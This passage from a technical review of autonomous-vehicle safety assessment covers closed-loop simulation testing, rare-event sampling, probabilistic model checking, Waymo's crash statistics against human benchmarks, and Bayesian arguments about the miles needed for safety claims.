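MNIST and CIFAR-10 images each contain one centred object from one of ten classes. Even the robots' tasks involved only a few known objects in surroundings that the researchers controlled. In the underwater study, a simulated robot had to recognise six objects in a water tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The ground robot was a real vehicle, and its detector had to distinguish five signs: stop, park, cycle, cross and one-way.

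For the underwater study, Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one label, because a cell can have only one correct answer. An ordinary street image may contain a dozen people and vehicles, so the assessor would have to define cells for each object instead of each image. A pedestrian whom the detector never proposed as an object would then have no cell.

The model also covers only classification. Dong and colleagues leave object location, detection timing and tracking for future work, although a vehicle needs all three to brake in time. They expect operational profiles to be easier to estimate for self-driving cars because companies have recorded millions of miles of driving. Those recordings would help with common conditions, but they still need labels and may contain only a few examples of the conditions in which a detector fails most often.

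A company with such recordings could check these methods directly by labeling a large random sample in full, calculating the detector's miss rate, and seeing whether the methods come close to it with a tenth of the labels. The sampling experiments made this comparison for digits and small photographs. The closest comparison for the profile-and-robustness model is the two-dimensional example, where the estimate was too low by a factor of almost four.

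## Assessing learned planning and control in closed loop

Recorded images can show how often a detector fails, because the detector has no influence on the next image it receives. But when a planner or controller steers or brakes, it changes the vehicle's position, the next sensor readings and the reactions of other drivers. *Open-loop* testing uses recorded drives, which continue in the same way whatever the planner decides, so it leaves out these effects. In *closed-loop* testing, the system's actions change what it meets next.

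Suppose a learned controller adjusts the steering ten times a second, and each adjustment moves the car 1 cm too far to the right. If d is the car's distance from the middle of the lane, then

next d = a · d + 1 cm

where a describes how the controller reacts to the distance it has already drifted. With a = 0.9, it corrects a tenth of the drift each time, and the car settles 10 cm off centre. With a = 1, it ignores the drift, and the car is 1 metre off centre after ten seconds. With a = 1.02, it makes the drift slightly worse each time, and the car is more than 3 metres off. In a recording of a driver who stays in the middle of the lane, d is always close to 0, so all three controllers show the same error of 1 cm.

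The operational profile therefore depends on the planner under test. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, write the probability of one stretch of simulated driving as

P(x) = P(s₀) · P(u₀|s₀) · P(u₁|s₁) · … · P(u_T|s_T)

Here sₖ is the position and speed of every vehicle at step k, including the automated one, and uₖ is what the other vehicles do next. A traffic model supplies the probabilities, but the planner helps determine every state after the first.

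*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Autoware, an open-source ADS, stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light. Its prediction module did not account for traffic lights, so it predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive through a red light. Human drivers seldom stop there, so a profile built from their driving would give this situation almost no weight, although Autoware may encounter it regularly. The profile for a planner can only fix what the planner does not control, such as the weather, the roads and how other people behave in a given situation, and the test has to generate everything else.

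### Failure over a whole scenario

A demand on a planner is a whole scenario, such as one left turn or one car cutting in. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, define its failure probability as

p = P(f(X) < γ)

X stands for everything random in the scenario, f(X) is a safety score for the completed run, and γ is a threshold. If the score is the smallest gap to another vehicle and the threshold is 10 cm, p is the probability of a collision or a very near miss.

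The definition of a scenario has to include its length. For a simulated three-lane motorway, Feng and colleagues calculate that plain simulation needs 100 million tests of 400 metres to reach a given precision, but only 1.7 million tests of 25 km. Fewer long tests are needed because each has more opportunities for a crash, and the total distance is about 40 million km in both cases.

The reported failure rate also depends on how failures are counted. Liu and colleagues run each test case three times and count it as failed if any run ends in a collision. Under this rule, a vehicle that crashes in 10% of runs fails a case 27% of the time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises published failure rates that lack evidence of statistical validity. One set of scenarios it examined contained only four distinct scenarios, and another 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did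 not affect the vehicle's driving.

The developer can convert scenario results into a crash rate per mile with the same weighted sum, using scenario types in place of weather conditions. Werling and colleagues describe a mode of simulation that starts from the dangerous situation and covers only the few seconds of the vehicle's reaction. If a close cut-in happens once per 1,000 miles and the vehicle crashes in one in a million of them, cut-ins cause one crash per billion miles.

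Within each type, the developer draws the details from a distribution. Liu and colleagues estimated the distribution of gaps and relative speeds in cut-ins from 11,701 recorded examples. By the formula for failure-free demands, that many independent examples could include no instance of a kind of cut-in that makes up 1 in 3,900 of the total. Any claim about one-in-a-million events therefore relies on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond the recorded data.

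### Plain simulation

The simplest method is to draw N scenarios at random, simulate them and count the failures. Norden and colleagues give the number of runs needed for a relative error of ε:

N ≈ (1 − p) / (p · ε²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% would take 1 / (0.000001 × 0.01), or about 100 million runs. These would contain about 100 failures, with a standard error of about 10. Showing only that the probability is at most one in a million, at 95% confidence, would take 3 million runs without a failure.

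In a study of an automated truck, 2,000 simulated cut-ins took just over 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine. Running them on many machines would cost about $1.6 million at the study's price of $1.20 an hour. A large company could afford that once, but not for every scenario type after every software change. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend rare-event methods whenever the simulation runs the vehicle's actual software, which takes far more computing than running a simplified model of it.

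### Importance sampling and learned traffic

Importance sampling simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and corrects for this with weights, as DeepEST does with suspicious images. A simulated crash in scenario x has weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the scenario's probability on the road and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. For example, if other cars brake sharply in 1 of 10,000 encounters on the road but in half of the simulated ones, a crash after sharp braking has weight 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002.

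Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary traffic provides little to learn from, since hardly any moment can lead to a crash, so they removed the uncritical moments from the training data. In their basic experiment, on a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.8% of time steps.

The vehicle under test crashed 1.58 times per 10 million runs in natural traffic and 3.21 times per 1,000 runs in the learned traffic. Each crash in the learned traffic therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash in estimating the natural crash rate. Estimating that rate to within 30% at 90% confidence took 190 million runs in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the learned traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Testing a second driving model was about 1,000 times faster in the learned traffic than in natural traffic,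 without retraining the traffic.

Feng and colleagues call the method unbiased, meaning that its expected result equals that of their *simulated* natural traffic. Their check of this was imprecise because the 234 million runs in natural traffic contained only about 37 crashes, so a bias of a quarter could have gone unnoticed. In one version of the training, the network learned from manoeuvres it had chosen itself. The resulting test was biased and underestimated the crash rate, so they switched to a fixed rule for choosing manoeuvres.

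A real car running Autoware also drove on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic.

As with DeepEST, a single test can be badly wrong if it rarely samples one cause of failure. If half of a planner's crashes involve merging lorries and the simulator makes those lorries 1,000 times rarer, most tests would report only half the true crash rate. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, warn that a common way of designing importance sampling can do much worse than plain simulation when a failure can happen in more than one likely way. The ordinary error estimate is least reliable when the runs have missed a cause of failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an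 estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of runs.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which physicists introduced in the 1950s, approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. The version that Norden and colleagues use works like this:

1. Simulate N random scenarios and rank them by safety score.
2. Keep the most dangerous share, for example the worst tenth. The score at the cut-off is the first level.
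3. Replace the discarded scenarios with copies of the ones that remain, and vary each copy at random without letting it rise above the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the shares.

Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the N runs at each level are independent, the squared relative error of one level is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N), or 9/N. The squared errors of the six levels add up to about 54/N. For a relative error of 10%, 54/N must equal 0.01, so N is 5,400, and six levels take 32,400 runs. Plain simulation would take 100 million runs, about 3,000 times as many.

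The calculation assumes that the levels are equally likely, which gives the smallest error for a fixed number of levels. If the first five levels each have a probability of 0.5 and the last has a probability of 0.000032, the same precision takes about 19 million runs. Choosing the levels during the simulation largely solves this problem. Cérou and Guyader prove that, for large N, adaptive levels are as precise as the best fixed ones.

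Independence is harder to achieve. After the first level, the algorithm copies 540 scenarios about ten times each to make 5,400, and the copies are identical until it varies them. Each variation requires another simulation, so making ten variations per replaced scenario raises the total from 32,400 runs to about 250,000, and the copies may still resemble each other. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate is right on average if the new scenarios come exactly from the correct distribution. Copying and varying scenarios meets that condition only approximately.

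The choice of safety score can matter even more. The ideal score is the probability that the current situation will end in failure, but *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) points out that computing it is usually harder than solving the original problem. Developers therefore use substitutes such as the smallest gap. If a planner handles close traffic well but never reacts to an overturned lorry, a search for ever smaller gaps between moving cars may not find that failure. The estimated failure probability would then be precise but far too low.

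Norden and colleagues applied splitting to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, on simulated motorways. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles by then, which would mean more than 8,000 failures at that rate, but they found no publicly discussed incidents. Supervising drivers may have prevented most of the crashes, or the simulation may have overestimated the failure rate.

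According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that consulted practitioners, companies already use similar techniques but have difficulty with scenarios that have many variables. Varying the gap and speed of one car is easy, but a busy junction has dozens of such variables, and most random changes to them don't affect the danger.

### Perception errors in the simulator

A *perception error model* adds mistakes to the perfect object list that many simulators give the planner, by removing objects, moving them or reporting them late. The developer can take the error rates from tests of the real detector, but must also model how long errors last. If a detector misses a car in 5% of frames and each miss is independent, the chance of five misses in a row starting at a given frame is 1 in 3.2 million. If a miss is instead followed by another 80% of the time, the chance is 1 in 49. In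 the stopped-car study by Salay and colleagues, missing the car for about five frames in a row could be enough for a collision, so two error models with the same miss rate could give very different crash rates.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an automated truck's planner by adding random errors to the position of a car cutting in ahead. The typical error along the road was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, so 2 metres for a car 50 metres away. In 2,000 runs of plain simulation the truck never hit the car, while a simple driving model crashed in 40% of runs.

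Warner and colleagues then searched for errors that would cause a crash. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find likely sequences of errors that end in a collision, and 94.6% of its 300 final runs ended in one. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of sequences. It produced nine collisions in 300 runs, but these involved more likely errors and were more varied. In four of the nine, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues class the other five as planner failures.

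These percentages measure how well the search works, not how often the truck crashes. Only the 2,000 plain runs bound the crash probability, giving an upper bound of 0.15% per cut-in at 95% confidence for this scenario and error model.

Warner and colleagues treat their perception error model as a specification and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. They did not measure the truck's actual perception errors, and the argument holds only if those errors are also as short-lived as the simulated ones. In the model, the error at each step is independent of the last, so 20 consecutive errors of more than one standard deviation in the same direction have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶. A badly calibrated sensor could produce such a run on every trip, with no single error larger than the specification allows. The model also leaves out cars that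 the truck fails to detect.

### Probabilistic model checking

Simulation samples some of the possible runs. *Probabilistic model checking* instead calculates the probability of failure over all runs of a simplified model with a limited number of states. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to assess perception and control together.

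One method divides the possible positions and speeds into small tiles, places the system in each tile many times and records where its perception estimates that it is. It then replaces each measured frequency with a confidence interval. Because the controller and the laws of motion are known, the method can also calculate which tiles the system could reach next after each estimate. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of success across all values within the intervals.

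Using the worst value in each interval is cautious, and the caution compounds when probabilities are multiplied. If perception misses an obstacle in 3 of 200 tests, the estimated miss rate is 1.5%, but the 95% interval extends to 4.3%. Using 4.3% instead of 1.5% makes the calculated probability of three independent misses in a row about 24 times as high.

Their first test system was a simulated agent that had to reach a target on a 12-by-12 square, with random noise in place of a camera. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates per tile, they could guarantee a success probability of at least 69% from the starting corner. In simulation, the agent succeeded in almost every run. They report 99.98% for another experiment with tiles of the same size, but do not state where the agent started.

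The second system was a toy car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill, with one neural network to estimate its position from images and another to control it. The guaranteed chance of reaching the top was 99.9%, but this was for a car already moving towards it at full speed.

Peper and colleagues also calculate how well the model fits a new environment. In the first system, the confidence in the fit was 65% to 78% in the original environment. Shifting the position estimates by about 2.5 units reduced the success rate to about 50% and the confidence to zero. They left out smaller shifts, which would be the hardest to detect. The reported confidence is the median over all tiles, so the model could be wrong in almost half of them without lowering the reported value. Their guarantee for new environments applies to a stricter version that uses the worst tile.

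The number of tiles is the main obstacle to using this method on the road. A car and a pedestrian, each with a two-dimensional position and a speed, already have six variables. Dividing each variable into 24 intervals, as in the first system, gives 191 million tiles, and 200 images per tile would total 38 billion. The model also draws a new random environment at every step, so it cannot represent fog that lasts for a whole approach.

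### Checking the simulator against the road

More efficient sampling only gives a more precise estimate of what happens in the simulator. Liu and colleagues checked their traffic simulator by filling it with simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with an actual rate of 3.00 in Michigan. The mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's. They had no real data to check traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights against.

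This is better evidence than most simulators have, but it concerns human drivers interacting with each other. When an automated vehicle stops on a green light, which is rare in human traffic, the drivers behind it may brake, swerve or overtake in ways the data barely cover. If developers also used the crash statistics to tune the simulator, the agreement would show only that the tuning worked.

Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles in this simulator, about 1,000 times the human rate, over about 3,500 laps of a virtual copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. *TeraSim* (2025) had reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. More than half of the drop in the ratio comes from a different figure for human drivers. Both sources report 936 hours of computing but different numbers of laps, so the two estimates may not be independent.

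The discrepancy is larger with earlier tests by Feng and colleagues, who also ran Autoware at Mcity. Their figure of 21 million plain tests implies a crash probability of about 1.4 in a million per test. Even if each test had covered only a tenth of a mile, the newer estimate would be about 200 times higher per mile. The software version, the route and the simulated traffic all changed between the studies, and any of these changes could explain the difference. A simulated crash rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of all three.

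Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, in simulation and on the real track, so the crashes came from Autoware's decisions. In one type of crash, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and did not slow down for a car that was clearly not going to stop. It also got stuck after changing its path in a roundabout, which led its developers to fix the software.

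Track tests can reveal differences between simulation and reality, but they cannot confirm very low failure probabilities. Let d be the share of scenarios in which the vehicle fails in the simulator but not on the road, or the reverse. The real failure probability is then at most the simulated one plus d. If 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios end the same way on the track and in the simulator, d could still be 0.3%, 3,000 times a simulated probability of one in a million. Showing that d is below one in a million would take 3 million matching track tests. Comparing braking distances and gaps instead of only crashes would give more information per test, but a claim of one in a million would still depend on an engineering argument about the simulator.

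### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. Liu and colleagues describe such systems as increasingly common. They have no fixed boundary between perception and planning, so several requirements and tests that depend on this boundary no longer apply:

| Requirement or test | What it depends on | In an end-to-end model |
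|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per pedestrian | A list of detected pedestrians | Nothing to measure, unless the model also produces a list |
| Separate failure limits for perception and planning | A boundary between the two | One limit for both |
| Planner test with a perfect or noisy object list | An input for the list | Not possible; the test needs simulated sensor data |
| Crash probability per manoeuvre | The vehicle's behaviour | Still applies |

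The pedestrian example in the fault tree allowed perception 5 failures in a million encounters and the planner 4. For an end-to-end model, the developer could only set a combined limit of 9. Testing that limit would take about 330,000 independent encounters without a failure, in closed loop and with realistic sensor data. Liu and colleagues suggest using newer sensor simulators for such systems. Their test track can also insert virtual cars into the camera images of a real vehicle. The simulator's validity then also depends on how realistic every image is.

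Some of the lost requirements could be restored if the model also reports intermediate results, such as the objects it has detected. A tester can calculate a miss rate for this list, but the model may not use the list when it steers. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the list omits 20 pedestrians and the vehicle fails to brake for 20. If they are the same 20, omissions from the list are a useful warning of failures to brake. If none are the same, improving the list may not make the vehicle safer. A stronger solution is to have a separate program check every planned path against the list and block any that would cause a collision, so that the vehicle's safety depends on the miss rate.

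Evidence from developers is limited. Three employees of Torc Robotics, which develops automated trucks, co-wrote the truck study. The study describes plain simulation as one layer of a broader validation programme, but gives no crash probability for the truck on the road. The truck's planner chooses paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them mathematically, and OpenPilot's planner in 2019 was also a conventional optimiser. The search and splitting methods treat the planner as a black box, so they should also work for a learned planner, but these two experiments do not show that they do.

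Researchers can test a complete vehicle without access to its software. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with the company's Full Self-Driving software, version 12.5.5, on a closed track. A dummy car turned across its path in five tests, and a child-sized dummy crossed the road in another five. The Tesla used only its own sensors and passed all ten. Even if these had been random encounters from real traffic, ten passes would only be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is at most 26%.

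## What miles driven on the road can show

The accuracy of a simulated crash rate depends on the simulator's traffic and sensor models. Driving on public roads avoids this problem because it tests the complete vehicle in real traffic and weather. Waymo's robotaxis have now driven more than 270 million miles on public roads without a human driver. That is enough to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers, but not enough to compare deaths. A crash rate for the whole vehicle also provides little information about any single component.

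### How many miles a claim needs

The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from RAND, an American research institute. It uses the failure-free formula and treats each mile as one demand. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. Automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

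More frequent events need fewer miles, and more ambitious claims need more:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

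The miles in the second row depend on the number of events needed. With x events, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the rate, so a margin of 20% takes 96 events, which are deaths in the first column. The miles in the third row depend on how much better the vehicle is than human drivers. If its death rate were only 5% lower than theirs, showing this would take 215 billion miles.

Demonstrating the EU's indicative limit would take 30 million hours of driving, or 750 million miles at 25 mph, far more than the RAND figure. At that speed, the limit allows one death per 250 million miles, whereas human drivers in the US caused one per 92 million.

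Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving alone. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until many automated vehicles are on the road. There are now enough on the road to measure injury rates accurately.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its fleet drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) previously reported 220 million up to March, so the fleet added about 51 million miles in three months.

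Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which its vehicle made contact, whoever was at fault. It draws 95% confidence intervals on its charts but does not print their limits. The intervals in the table below were calculated from crash counts derived from Waymo's published percentages, using the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates. They do not account for uncertainty in the human rate.

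| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

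Chance cannot explain differences this large. If the human benchmark is roughly right, the data show a real difference between automated and human driving on all three outcomes in the table when the five areas are combined.

Waymo has not driven enough miles in every city to show that its cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta they had none over 8.6 million miles, which appears in the data as a 100% reduction. But average human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's figures from the previous release, when 1.2 crashes were expected and none observed, and the chance of having none by luck was 30%. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 serious crashes and Waymo had none, so luck is not a plausible explanation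 there.

The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions. They had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier analysis by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, divided the crashes over 56.7 million miles into the same 11 types.

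### How fair the human benchmark is

The choice of benchmark matters more than the statistical uncertainty. Waymo's injury-crash rate of 0.67 per million miles is 82% lower than the local benchmark of 3.77. It would be only about 12% lower than Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, which is almost five times smaller than the local benchmark.

Most of this gap is justified. The national figure includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on city streets. The national figure also counts injured people, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in injury crashes. If two cars collide and one person is hurt, that is one injury but two crashed vehicles. Most of Waymo's crashes involve only one Waymo vehicle, so a fair human rate has to count vehicles too. For all police-reported crashes in the US in 2022, counting vehicles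 instead of crashes raises the rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. This correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion would be the same. Waymo does not make this correction for the other two outcomes.

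Minor collisions are the most frequent crashes, so they need the fewest miles to estimate a rate, but they have the least reliable human benchmark. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, and 41% of its reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers seldom call the police about such contact. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and almost 70% in another. If 60% are unreported, the true human rate is 2.5 times the police figure, and if 70% are, it is 3.3 times.

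Crash rates vary widely by location. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in San Francisco. The combined benchmark is the sum of the city rates, weighted by Waymo's miles in each city. Within each city, Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its vehicles drive most. It publishes the miles and crashes for each small map area, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

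The benchmark does not account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. According to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says the share of miles its fleet drives overnight is about four times the average person's. Since human crash rates are higher late at night, adjusting for this would probably raise the benchmark, which would favour Waymo. The benchmark also does not adjust separately for rain or darkness, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

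The UN rules set a stricter standard, a competent and careful driver. Waymo's benchmark cannot test this directly, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Still, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate about 80% below the average to match Waymo's. Newer cars explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, described on Waymo's page, the fleet had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

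Andrew J. Hawkins (2026), a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The criticism is fair for harm that involves no contact with a Waymo vehicle. If a robotaxi stops without warning and two cars behind it crash into each other, the comparison with human drivers leaves the crash out. It also leaves out a patient who reaches hospital late because a robotaxi blocked the ambulance. Police data also leave out human drivers who were not in the crash themselves, so the comparison of crashes is still consistent. But an automated vehicle might cause such harm more often than people do, and the crash rate would not show it.

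The count of serious crashes is also uncertain because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report. Only three cases are confirmed, so the total would double if three unknown cases proved serious, although six crashes instead of 58 would still be a reduction of 90%.

### Why deaths are still unsettled

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven enough miles for one. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over the distance it has driven.

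Of the three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, anywhere from none to all three could have been fatal. If none was fatal, the 95% upper bound over 271.3 million miles would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US average. If all three were fatal and killed one person each, the observed rate itself would be 1.1. The published figures are therefore consistent with a death rate much lower than that of human drivers, or no lower.

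The US average is also a poor benchmark for this fleet, because it includes freeways, lorries and motorcycles. The death rate for motorcycles alone is about 23 per 100 million miles. The average fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because cars became safer, so a claim to be safer than human drivers needs to state which year's average it uses.

The mileages in the RAND report are less daunting than they were in 2016 because fleets have grown. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives another 275 million miles in about 16 months. But detecting a 20% improvement in the death rate would require 11 billion miles, which would still take over 50 years at that pace. A large improvement would take much less time to detect.

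Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its system in the place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all the crashes in which it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of those in which it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal a new kind that only an automated vehicle would cause.

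### Using evidence from before the first mile

The RAND calculation uses only the distance driven without a death. Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the guidelines on statistical testing, wrote in a mailing-list message that its conclusion is right for an assessor with no other evidence (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He also noted that the calculation assumes the system and its use do not change.

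An assessor usually has other evidence, such as simulation results or the verification of a simple emergency-stop system, and Bayesian inference can include it. The assessor assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates (the *prior distribution*), then updates them with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

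*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Zhao and colleagues applied to automated vehicles in their 2020 study of operational testing, needs only three numbers from the assessor:

- an engineering goal ε, for example a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile
- the confidence θ, before any road testing, that the vehicle meets this goal
- a floor that no vehicle can beat, for example 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail

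Infinitely many prior distributions fit these three numbers. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. If the test has no failures, this worst case has only two possible failure rates. All the probability θ of meeting the goal sits exactly at ε, because a vehicle that only just meets the goal is the least likely of the good ones to pass. The remaining probability sits just above the claimed bound p, because a vehicle that only just violates the claim is the most likely of the bad ones to pass. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

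θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

For the claim that the vehicle is at least as safe as US drivers in 2013, at 95% confidence, the formula gives these distances:

| Confidence beforehand that the vehicle is 100 times safer | Miles without a death | Compared with 275 million |
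|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 201 million more |
| 50% | 273 million | about the same |
| 80% | 144 million | 131 million fewer |
| 90% | 69 million | 206 million fewer |
| 95% | 0 | no driving needed |

Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%. The last row shows that fewer miles are needed because the assessor starts out confident. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers is at least 95% sure that it is as safe as they are, before it has driven a mile. At 90%, the road test only has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1.

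The method makes θ explicit, so others can dispute it. But 90% confidence in a rate of about one death in 9 billion miles is itself a very strong claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of serious faults. That may be possible for a simple emergency-stop system, but a learned driving system has hardly any comparable predecessors with a long record.

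With θ at 90%, the same formula requires about 1.6 billion miles if there is one fatality, instead of 69 million. The worst case now places the good vehicles at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle is not one of them. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the requirement would be about 0.9 billion miles. The assessor should justify the floor as carefully as θ, because it has a large effect after the first death, though hardly any before.

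Assessors can also use the method to apply evidence from one city to another. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, with θ at 90%. If the assessor is 99% confident that city B is no more dangerous for the vehicle than city A, supporting the same claim in city B takes another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, it takes about 170 million, more than the 69 million needed in city A. City B can require more miles because the assessor had strong evidence about the vehicle in city A but has only a comparison for city B.

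### Popov's objection to pooled miles

RAND's calculation and conservative Bayesian inference both pool all miles into one total. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects that this ignores the operational profile. A developer could collect millions of miles on quiet motorways and use them to support a safety claim about city streets.

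His hypothetical example has five operating conditions, each with its own expected crash probability per mile. Three profiles divide the driving among them in different ways:

| Condition | Crash probability per mile | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0066 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
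| 5 | 0.0025 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Overall | | 0.0023 | 0.0039 | 0.0030 |

Profile 2 is the hardest because it has the most driving in condition 1. The same vehicle crashes about 70% more often under Profile 2 than under Profile 1. (One passage in Popov's text swaps Profiles 1 and 2, but his table is clear.)

Popov's method keeps a separate estimate for each condition and treats the shares of use as uncertain too, with a Dirichlet distribution. He then supposes that five cars drive 100 miles each without a crash:

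| Condition | Share assumed before | Miles without a crash | Share after | Crash probability before | Crash probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 127 | 22.8% | 0.0066 | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 123 | 22.2% | 0.0025 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% | 109 | 24.8% | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 76 | 17.7% | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 10% | 65 | 12.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |
| Overall | | 500 | | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |

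The vehicle now looks safer in every condition, yet its overall crash probability has gone up. For condition 1, the estimate starts at 2/(2 + 299), or 0.0066, as if the assessor had already seen 2 crashes in 301 miles. Another 127 clean miles lower it to 2/(2 + 426), or 0.0047. (Popov's table prints 326 instead of 426, but his result of 0.0047 is correct.)

The estimate rises only because the shares of use change. The assumed shares are given the weight of only 100 miles of evidence, so the 500 new miles outweigh them and more than double the share of condition 1. That change alone would raise the estimate from 0.0023 to 0.0031, but the absence of crashes lowers it to 0.0025.

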